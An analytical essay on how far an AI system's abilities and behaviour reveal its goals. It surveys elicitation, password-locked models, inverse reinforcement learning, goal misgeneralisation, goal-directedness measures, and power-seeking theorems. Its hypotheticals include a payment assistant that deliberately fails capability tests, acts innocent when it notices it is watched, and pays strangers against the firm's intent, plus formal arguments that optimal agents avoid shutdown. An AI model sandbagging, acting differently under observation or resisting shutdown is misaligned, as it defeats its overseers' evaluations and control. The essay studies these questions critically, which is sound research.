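Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to get the best performance a system is capable of. Harding and Sharadin point out that different methods affect different parts of the score. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps get the model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step mainly increases its chance of success when it does try. They also argue that a fair comparison should use the prompts that work best for each model, even if those prompts differ. The requirement that the model be trying rules out prompts that simply give away the answer.

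A model's score on a complex task can understate a particular ability. A model that puts events in the wrong order, for example, may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where the camera was. To measure how much scores understate an ability, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested 12 leading models that can process images and video as well as text. They broke ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and gave the models the correct answers to the earlier steps.

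On higher-level reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72%, which removed more than half of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, almost three-quarters of the errors remained. In one example, supplying the answer to one intermediate step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%, although this was not the step on which the model did worst by itself.

These gaps do not measure effort, because a correct intermediate answer completes part of the task for the model. But Hu and colleagues also supplied *incorrect* answers to the earlier steps, and this improved the results of ten of the 12 models on the higher-level reasoning tasks. These answers could not have helped by giving the models the right information, but they may have helped by showing which steps the task involved. If so, the unassisted scores were low partly because the models were not approaching the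 task in the right way. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not separately test what the models were trying to do.

A more direct way to study underperformance is to create it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored full performance without the password. In the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the capability was latent, not absent, though an evaluator using ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model lacked it. It is less clear how well this would work on a model that had learned to underperform in some other way.

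Further training can also create an ability. Harding and Sharadin treat the further-trained model as a new model, and count its success as indirect evidence about the old one if the further training was very small compared with the original training. This is sensible, but it leaves no sharp line between revealing a capability and teaching one. A locksmith who needs one reminder of how to open a safe probably had the ability already, unlike one who needs a month's course.

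Failures are harder to interpret than successes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing capability from a single failed question, since the wording may be ambiguous or the scoring program may parse the answer incorrectly. Even a thousand failures might result from the same bad prompt. One well-checked success under the right conditions can overturn a claim that a model can't do something, but nobody can test every set of conditions in which it might succeed.

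### Whose outcome it is

A goal-first theorist is right that every capability is a capability to do something. Someone has to specify the outcome, often in some detail, as the different versions of the lock show. People usually specify outcomes they care about, so a list of an AI system's capabilities will partly reflect the interests of whoever compiled it. For example, a firm may list every way its payment assistant could send money without checking whether the assistant could write a sonnet.

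But the outcome does not have to be one of the system's own goals. The guard is able to open the safe even without wanting to, and the copy of the payment assistant that pays only suppliers is still able to pay a stranger. Even the conditional analysis, which comes closest of these accounts to mentioning a goal, depends only on what would happen if the agent tried. It is therefore not circular to list a system's capabilities first and then ask what they suggest about its goals.

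It is hard to find out which capabilities belong on the list. To test a capability, an evaluator has to get the system to work towards the evaluator's outcome, at least during the test. If the payment assistant had the goal of paying whoever emailed last, and could recognise a test, it might do badly when the firm checked whether it could edit the payee list. The firm would then leave that capability off the list of capabilities because of a goal it did not know the assistant had.

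## What abilities and behaviour leave open about an agent's goals

If an assistant fails a test on purpose because of some goal, the firm that owns it would want to know that goal. The firm may not be able to trust the assistant's own account, but it knows roughly what the assistant can do and can watch what it does. People argued about whether such evidence could establish a purpose well before anyone built software agents.

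In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purpose in terms of outward behaviour. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. One of their examples was a target-seeking torpedo, which we can call purposeful under this definition without attributing a mind to it.

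The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the same behaviour can fit several goals. When a torpedo hits a ship, for example, it also reaches the loudest engine in the area and a spot three metres under water. Its path leads to all three, so we can't tell from the path which one it was seeking. Scheffler also pointed out that the object of a goal may be missing, as when a cat waits outside an empty mousehole.

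Firing a second torpedo would help the navy work out which of several possible goals explains the first one's behaviour. If the navy puts a noisy buoy next to a silent ship, a torpedo that seeks noise should hit the buoy rather than the ship. The navy would learn more from this test than from watching a hundred torpedoes hit noisy ships.

### Withdrawing an option

Suppose the payment assistant has time for one payment before the bank closes. It can pay a supplier, a stranger or the tax office. If it strictly prefers one outcome to the other in every pair, it could rank the three in six ways. All six rankings are compatible with the list of options, so the firm learns nothing about the assistant's ranking from that list.

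The assistant pays the stranger, which leaves only the two rankings with the stranger at the top. The next day the firm takes away the assistant's ability to edit the payee list. The assistant can no longer pay the stranger and pays the supplier instead, which leaves only the ranking with the stranger first and the supplier second.

| Ranking, from most to least preferred | After it pays the stranger | After it loses that option and pays the supplier |
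|---|---|---|
| Supplier, stranger, tax office | Excluded | Excluded |
| Supplier, tax office, stranger | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tax office, supplier, stranger | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tax office, stranger, supplier | Excluded | Excluded |
| Stranger, tax office, supplier | Possible | Excluded |
| Stranger, supplier, tax office | Possible | Possible |

The method also works for longer lists. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible strict rankings, but the firm can identify the assistant's ranking from nine choices if it withdraws each outcome after the assistant chooses it.

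The firm had to know the assistant's abilities to do this. If the tax office had been unavailable on the first day, paying the stranger would have left three possible rankings instead of two. A choice is evidence about a goal only in relation to the options the agent turned down. So abilities do not reveal the goal by themselves, but the firm can learn about the goal by changing the assistant's abilities and watching how it responds.

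This inference assumes that the assistant has a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same when its options change, that it always chooses the highest-ranked outcome available, and that it knows what its options are.

The firm can partly check this assumption by removing an option the assistant did not choose. If the assistant prefers paying the stranger to everything else, blocking payments to the tax office should not change its choice.

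Some sensible people would fail this check. For example, a polite guest might always leave the largest slice of cake and take the second largest. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If the host withdraws that slice, she takes the small one, and the host concludes that she ranks the slices medium, small, large. But if the host had withdrawn the large slice instead, she would have taken the small one and left the medium. No single ranking of the slices fits all these choices, although the rule "take as much as is polite" explains them.

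An assistant could cause more trouble than the guest. If it realised the firm had removed the editing tool because of the stranger, it might pay the supplier to look innocent, and the firm would mistake this response to being watched for a second preference.

Even a correct ranking might not reflect a goal, since a fixed rule that goes down a list of payees and skips unavailable ones would produce the same choices.

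### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Machine-learning researchers face a harder version of this problem, because most agents act many times and each action affects later options. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes a policy and tries to work out the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is never small, and it always includes rewards that are the same whatever happens, because they make every policy optimal.

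Even if we know an agent's policy, we may need to know its reward to predict how it would act if conditions changed. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict how investors would respond to the tax, we need to know what they want as well as how they trade today. Economists tried to infer preferences from choices for this reason long before machine learning, under the name of revealed preference.

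Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay where it is or go through the door, and it does each half the time. Perhaps it gets no reward for anything. But it could also have these rewards:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 |
| Go from A to B | −0.5 |
| Stay in B | 0.5 |
| Go from B to A | 1 |

Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.5, meaning that it values a reward one step away half as much as the same reward now. Being in B is worth 1 more to it than being in A. Going from A to B therefore gives 0.5 less reward now than staying, but the benefit of being in B one step later is worth 0.5 now, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. In B, leaving gives 0.5 more reward now than staying but loses the same later benefit. The robot is indifferent everywhere, just as it would be with no rewards.

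Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this sort of ambiguity is always present when one observes a single policy. They assume that the agent tries every action sometimes, but chooses better actions more often. Let π(a|s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. One can then give each state any value v(s) one likes, and exactly one reward function will produce both the policy and those values:

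f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, λ controls how random the agent's choices are, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. For an agent with 25 states and five actions, the reward function has 125 numbers. The policy fixes 100 of them, leaving one free number for each state.

Observing a more patient robot could resolve the ambiguity. If its discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1, a robot with the rewards in the table will choose to be in B about 60% of the time, while a robot with no rewards will still be indifferent.

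Changing the robot's abilities would also work. Suppose the door out of A sticks half the time, and the robot loses 0.5 each time it tries the door, whether or not it opens. With the original discount factor, a robot with the rewards in the table will try the door only about 45% of the time. A robot with no rewards will behave as before.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two agents have different discount factors, or their actions have sufficiently different effects, then at most one reward function fits both agents, apart from an added constant. If none fits, the agents did not share a reward function or did not choose in the way the theorem assumes.

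Rolland and colleagues turn "sufficiently different" into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which is easy to check. They also prove that behaviour can't reveal a reward for something that changes independently of the agent and of everything else in its environment. Suppose the robot gets a reward for sunshine. It can't affect the weather, so the reward doesn't change any of its choices, and nobody could discover it by watching any number of similar robots. An agent's abilities therefore limit which of its preferences its behaviour can reveal.

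The observer also has to know how patient the agents are, as measured by their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward function fitted both experts, but about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. If the discount factors are unknown, observing a second agent may therefore leave the observer confident in a wrong answer.

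An observer who can design the agent's environments can learn much more about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if the observer can freely choose what each action does, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, choosing experiments greedily is still within logarithmic factors of the best choice. Few people studying a deployed AI system have this much control over its surroundings, but a developer with a good simulator might come close.

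Some ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, and analyses how much this matters for different uses of the learned reward function. Someone who only wants to predict what the impatient robot will do in its present rooms can assume either the rewards in the table or no rewards at all. The choice matters a great deal if they intend to make the robot more patient or change the door.

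### Separating goals from mistakes

These methods assume that the agent is at least fairly good at getting what it wants. Without this assumption, the firm's inference about the payment assistant also fails. An assistant that always chose the outcome it liked least would have made the same two payments if it ranked the tax office first, the supplier second and the stranger last. Withdrawing more options would not help, because choosing the worst outcome from one ranking always gives the same result as choosing the best from the reverse ranking.

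It is natural to reply that an assistant that tries to get what it wants is a simpler explanation than one that perversely does the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that simplicity can't do this job. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Some absurd combinations produce exactly the observed behaviour:

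- The planner is perfectly rational, and the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does.
- The planner ignores the reward and follows the observed policy.
- The planner is perfectly perverse, and the agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does.

Each of these takes only slightly longer to describe than the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a human, with real goals and particular biases, also has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. It will probably be longer, because it also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Preferring the shortest description could therefore lead us to choose a false account.

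Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this argument may prove too much. We could also divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, yet scientists seem to do well by looking for simple laws. This is a good reason to think simplicity may help here too, though it doesn't give us a method for finding an agent's goals. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues explored a more practical approach, learning an agent's biases from tasks where its goal is already known and then using them to infer its goals elsewhere. This requires the biases to carry over between tasks, which is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

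The problem is less serious for a firm that only wants to know where its money will go, because the ordinary and perverse explanations of the payment assistant predict the same payments. But if the firm tried to help the assistant by correcting its mistakes, it would need to know which explanation was right. If the perverse one was, repairing the assistant's planner would make it start paying the tax office.

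### Checking whether the agent adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

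- if it chooses right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it chooses left, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese should therefore choose right. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, the two chances swap, and the mouse should choose left once it has learned about the change. It should also switch to left if the ice stays the same but the cheese usually appears on the left.

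The mouse may seem to have two goals, being on the right and getting cheese. To separate them, the experimenter can make cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. This is a better test than watching the mouse succeed many times, because it can distinguish a means from an end.

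The same approach can expose goals that designers didn't intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If that model comes from past data about how people reacted to recommendations, then a change in how recommendations influence people would change the model, and so the system's policy. On this definition, the system would therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it might seem to have no reason to change them.

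A thermostat is an agent in the broad sense but not by this standard, because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns usually doesn't meet the standard, but the training process that produced it does. A language model might be an exception, since some models can change their plans when they read that a tool now works differently.

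Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change the experimenter makes, which is even more demanding than the consistency assumption about the payment assistant. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

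### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Real agents make mistakes, so a score would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is based on Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that we can attribute a goal when it helps to predict behaviour.

To calculate MEG for a proposed goal, one first predicts how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence. The prediction for each level is the most random policy that achieves that level of success. One then selects the level that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour. The score is how much better than chance this prediction is, measured by the average log probability it gave to the agent's actions.

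Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. Using natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. One that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could be given a negative score, but this would assume that it isn't just very bad at getting what it wants.

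An agent always scores zero for goal-directedness towards a goal it cannot affect, even if it has that goal. A robot that likes sunny days would score zero for sunshine, and so would one that was indifferent to the weather. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend treating their score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

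One of their experiments illustrates Scheffler's objection. An agent moved around a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a reward for reaching a goal region and a penalty for falling off a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and calculated the best policy each time. As the region grew, the score for the actual reward fell, because a larger region is easier to reach. But when a program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than the reward it was maximising.

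MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's outcomes as for next week's. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer doesn't have to wait until next week for evidence. But finding out what the agent ultimately cares about would still require a test like the one with the cheese.

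Their measure can also become trivial. If any goal is allowed, every agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. A language model would seem perfectly directed at producing the text it produces, which doesn't explain its behaviour.

### What broad competence does reveal

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves as its main result that we can recover a model of the world from the behaviour of a generally capable agent. The theorem does not recover the agent's goal, although a very capable agent makes fewer mistakes, which might seem to make its goal easier to infer.

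The proof uses the agent's choices between carefully designed goals. Imagine a lever that turns on a lamp 70% of the time. Before an agent pulls the lever ten times, we let it choose whether its goal is for the lamp to light more than six times or to light six times or fewer. A competent agent will choose "more than six", which has a 65% chance of success. If we raise the threshold to seven, it will choose "seven or fewer", which has a 62% chance. From the point at which it switches, we can infer that the lamp lights about 70% of the time, even if we have never seen the lever. The estimate becomes more accurate with longer sequences and more competent agents.

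In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment works infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They give the agent a goal and infer from its choices how the environment works. They can learn what the agent knows this way only because they set its goal. If we assumed the agent wanted the lamp on when it actually wanted it to stay off, we might wrongly conclude that the lever was faulty.

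The theorem covers agents that can achieve fairly long sequences of aims in an environment they fully observe. It does not apply to agents that only care about the next step. For the agents it covers, extensive ability implies a good deal about what is inside the agent but nothing about its own goals, if it has any.

### When training doesn't separate two goals

A classic 2022 experiment showed that an agent can keep its abilities in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation.

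In training, getting the coin and reaching the end amounted to the same thing, so the agent's perfect record couldn't show which one it was pursuing, just as a hit on a noisy ship doesn't show whether a torpedo seeks ships or noise. Moving the coin gave the agent a choice between the two. Even then, it could have been trying to reach the end wall or just to keep moving right, and telling those goals apart would take another experiment.

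Langosco and colleagues also found that putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described similar failures in other systems, including a language model that had learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a pointless question before evaluating it.

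Later work complicates the idea that such an agent has simply learned the wrong goal. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network from the 2022 experiments that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers identified 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly control where the network went by altering them. If the network ranked outcomes, its ranking varied with the situation, which breaks the consistency assumption.

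Other researchers have looked for remedies. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could get an agent to pursue the coin in CoinRun without any new information about rewards. Most of these experiments involved small networks in simple games. They show that a system can keep its skills while pursuing something its designers didn't intend, but not how often this happens in much larger systems.

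### Is there anything to measure?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard make the broadest objection to these methods in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Part of their case is a modern version of Scheffler's objection. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. However precisely we describe a goal, we can always add another condition and ask whether that was part of the goal.

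The usual causal models contain a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may bluff by moving away from it, so each mouse's behaviour depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. Calculations that take this into account quickly become unmanageable. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what either mouse wants.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace. This conclusion seems too strong, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense, and raw weights are a difficult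 place to look. Mini and colleagues looked instead at a network's activity while it solved mazes, and found signals they could use to redirect it.

The best answer to the broader argument is that these measurements are relative to a choice of variables, but that this doesn't make them subjective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed and get the same result. Similarly, two laboratories that agree on the possible goals and on which changes to make can run the same experiment on a mouse and find that it follows the cheese and not the corner. If they want to know whether it prefers cheddar to mozzarella, they can offer it both. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers are transparent about the assumptions.

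This answer justifies conclusions only about differences that someone has tested. The firm can discover that its assistant prefers paying strangers to paying suppliers, because it can offer both options and then withdraw one. But two assistants that have never been able to borrow money could make identical payments in every test so far, even though only one of them would take out a loan to pay more strangers if it could. The firm could distinguish them only by letting them try to borrow, preferably in a simulation.

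## Predicting behaviour from the available options alone

If the firm can't run such a simulation, it could still try to predict its assistant's behaviour from the options available to it, because some moves are useful for almost any purpose. For example, we expect a stranger to pick up a €100 note from an empty street even if we don't know what she will spend it on. If the same reasoning works for AI systems, it is the best evidence that abilities can predict behaviour when the goal is unknown.

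Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind about AI in 2008, and Nick Bostrom published its best-known version in 2012. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims would be useful to an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many, if not all, of these aims are ways of gaining or keeping power.

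Bostrom did not specify how to count goals, or how many of them make a "wide range".

### Counting the goals that favour a move

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021). In their setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on its state. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what an optimal policy would do under each one. A policy is optimal if no other would collect more reward.

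They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Unlike empowerment, which counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart, this measures how well the agent could do on average across different goals.

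Suppose a robot stands at a junction and cares only about where it ends up. Turning left leads to a single final outcome, while turning right leads to a room with three exits, each leading to a different final outcome. When the values of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the state on the left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

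Turner and colleagues' argument does not need the values to be drawn independently. If the four values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the left outcome is best in six of the 24 possible orders. In each of those six, swapping the left outcome's value with that of a particular outcome on the right makes turning right optimal. This swap never turns two different orders into the same one, so at least as many orders must favour right as favour left. The argument also works in more complicated environments if the part on the right contains a copy of the part on the left, once the states are relabelled.

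Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so it resembles the single outcome on the left. Turner and colleagues prove that avoiding any one such state is optimal under most reward functions, provided the agent maximises its average reward over the long run and has enough other states where it could remain. In Pac-Man, for example, escaping from a nearby ghost is optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

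A move that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a power of 2/3. Going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3, because gaining the extra power is a detour for most goals.

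### Where an assumption about goals enters

Suppose training makes the left outcome best for the robot with probability 0.9. The probability that turning right is optimal then falls from 0.75 to 0.1, although the robot's moves and outcomes have not changed. Turning right is still optimal under 18 of the 24 orders, but training has put 90% of the probability on the six under which turning left is optimal.

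The prediction of 3/4 therefore depended on an assumption about the robot's goals, that each outcome was equally likely to be its favourite. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

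Training does not have to be very reliable to overturn the prediction. Suppose it makes the left outcome best with probability q, and otherwise leaves the four values random. Turning right is then optimal with probability (1 − q) × 3/4, which is less than one half if q is more than 1/3. If the room had a million exits, q would have to be more than about 1/2. A defender of the prediction could plausibly reply that training is more likely to fail when there are a million outcomes to get wrong, but we would need evidence about training to check this, since counting exits is not enough.

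### Agents that are not optimal

Few real agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if any settings that make it favour A can be rearranged to make it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the robot, the settings are the four values and n is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

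The settings can be something other than rewards. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. An agent that chooses A whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. A payment assistant would be retargetable if it paid whoever its instructions named, but not if it could pay only one fixed supplier.

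Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. They discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the items it holds at the end, with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. An agent that knows how to reach both might stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but it would leave if the rewards were swapped. DQN, an older algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so it would stay there whatever the rewards were.

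This makes the result relevant to more realistic systems, but the count becomes a worse guide to any one of them. If an agent responds to its settings, its developer can steer it, and developers do not choose settings at random. A firm that wants to predict its assistant's behaviour therefore needs to know which settings the developer chose.

Turner also developed reservations about his earlier theorems. In the paper with Tadepalli, he warns that a reward shapes what an agent learns without guaranteeing that the agent will try to get the reward. He has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, and he thinks the work on retargetability has a better chance of applying to realistic training. This concession is about how agents work, and predicting their behaviour still requires knowing which settings are likely.

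### What training leaves undecided

The CoinRun experiment showed that several goals can fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls these the training-compatible goals. It considers an agent that faces a new situation and can either shut down or carry on.

Suppose shutting down is best under one of the compatible goals. Swapping the rewards of states that never came up in training doesn't change how well the goal fits the training behaviour, so we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some new state that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other reward repeatedly. If its discount factor is 0.9 and it can enter the new state immediately and stay there, the total discounted reward is ten times the reward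 for a single visit. Carrying on is therefore best after the swap.

If the agent can reach n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three states, this minimum is again 3/4.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. They also assume that training selects one of the compatible goals at random, which seems especially doubtful.

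CoinRun, their own example, illustrates the problem. If the agent's goal had been chosen at random from the compatible set, the rewards for positions in the new levels would have been arbitrary, and we would expect the agent to head for arbitrary places rather than so often for the end of the level. Something other than chance seems to have determined where it went, and we would have to study the training to find out what.

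### Having power and paying for it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still rejects most of Bostrom's list. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

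Gallow points out that a cost is something the agent doesn't want. Replying that a superintelligent system could get resources at little cost therefore assumes something about its desires, when we were supposed to know nothing about them.

Gallow then calculates which choices become more likely than chance when an agent's desires are random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.) He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. The bias towards having more choices later fits the robot example, so he can accept it while denying that getting rich or staying alive usually gives an agent more choices in the same way.

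Tarsney defends a version of the convergence thesis. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility under a random utility function, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high value. One position gives this agent more power than another if it offers every option the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power.

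If extra abilities widen an agent's range of possible results in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position that provides them and will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose the values of four outcomes are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. An agent that must take one at random gets 0.5 on average. It would accept any risk below 50% of ending up with the worst outcome in exchange for being able to choose freely. This partly answers Gallow, because it gives a case in which power is worth a risk. But how much risk the agent will accept still depends on its values.

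In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what his random agent will probably do, and a version of his example with four outcomes shows why.

| What the agent likes | Value of ruling out one outcome and leaving the rest equally likely | Value of raising one outcome to 1/2 and leaving the rest at 1/6 each |
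|---|---|---|
| Three of the outcomes equally, but not the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one of the outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers an option that lets it rule out an outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers an option that makes its favourite outcome more likely. We can't predict which option is more likely to be chosen without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

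This limitation matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they expected to do very well without it or pursuing it had very large downsides. In a world where many agents hold one another in check and grabbing power is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

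### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to these theorems. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument.

One objection is that showing that agents will avoid shutdown, or even that they will seek some power, is not enough to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent might want power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to save the whales. Tarsney agrees that power need not come at anyone else's expense. If a group of friends are so deferential that they will accept any pizza topping one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the topping. These points limit what would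 follow from a successful prediction, but they do not refute the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example casts doubt on that prediction too. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

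The same thing can happen to the robot. If shutdown, the left outcome, were split into nine versions by time of day, there would be 12 outcomes in total. If their values were independent, turning right would be optimal with probability 3/12, or 1/4, instead of 3/4.

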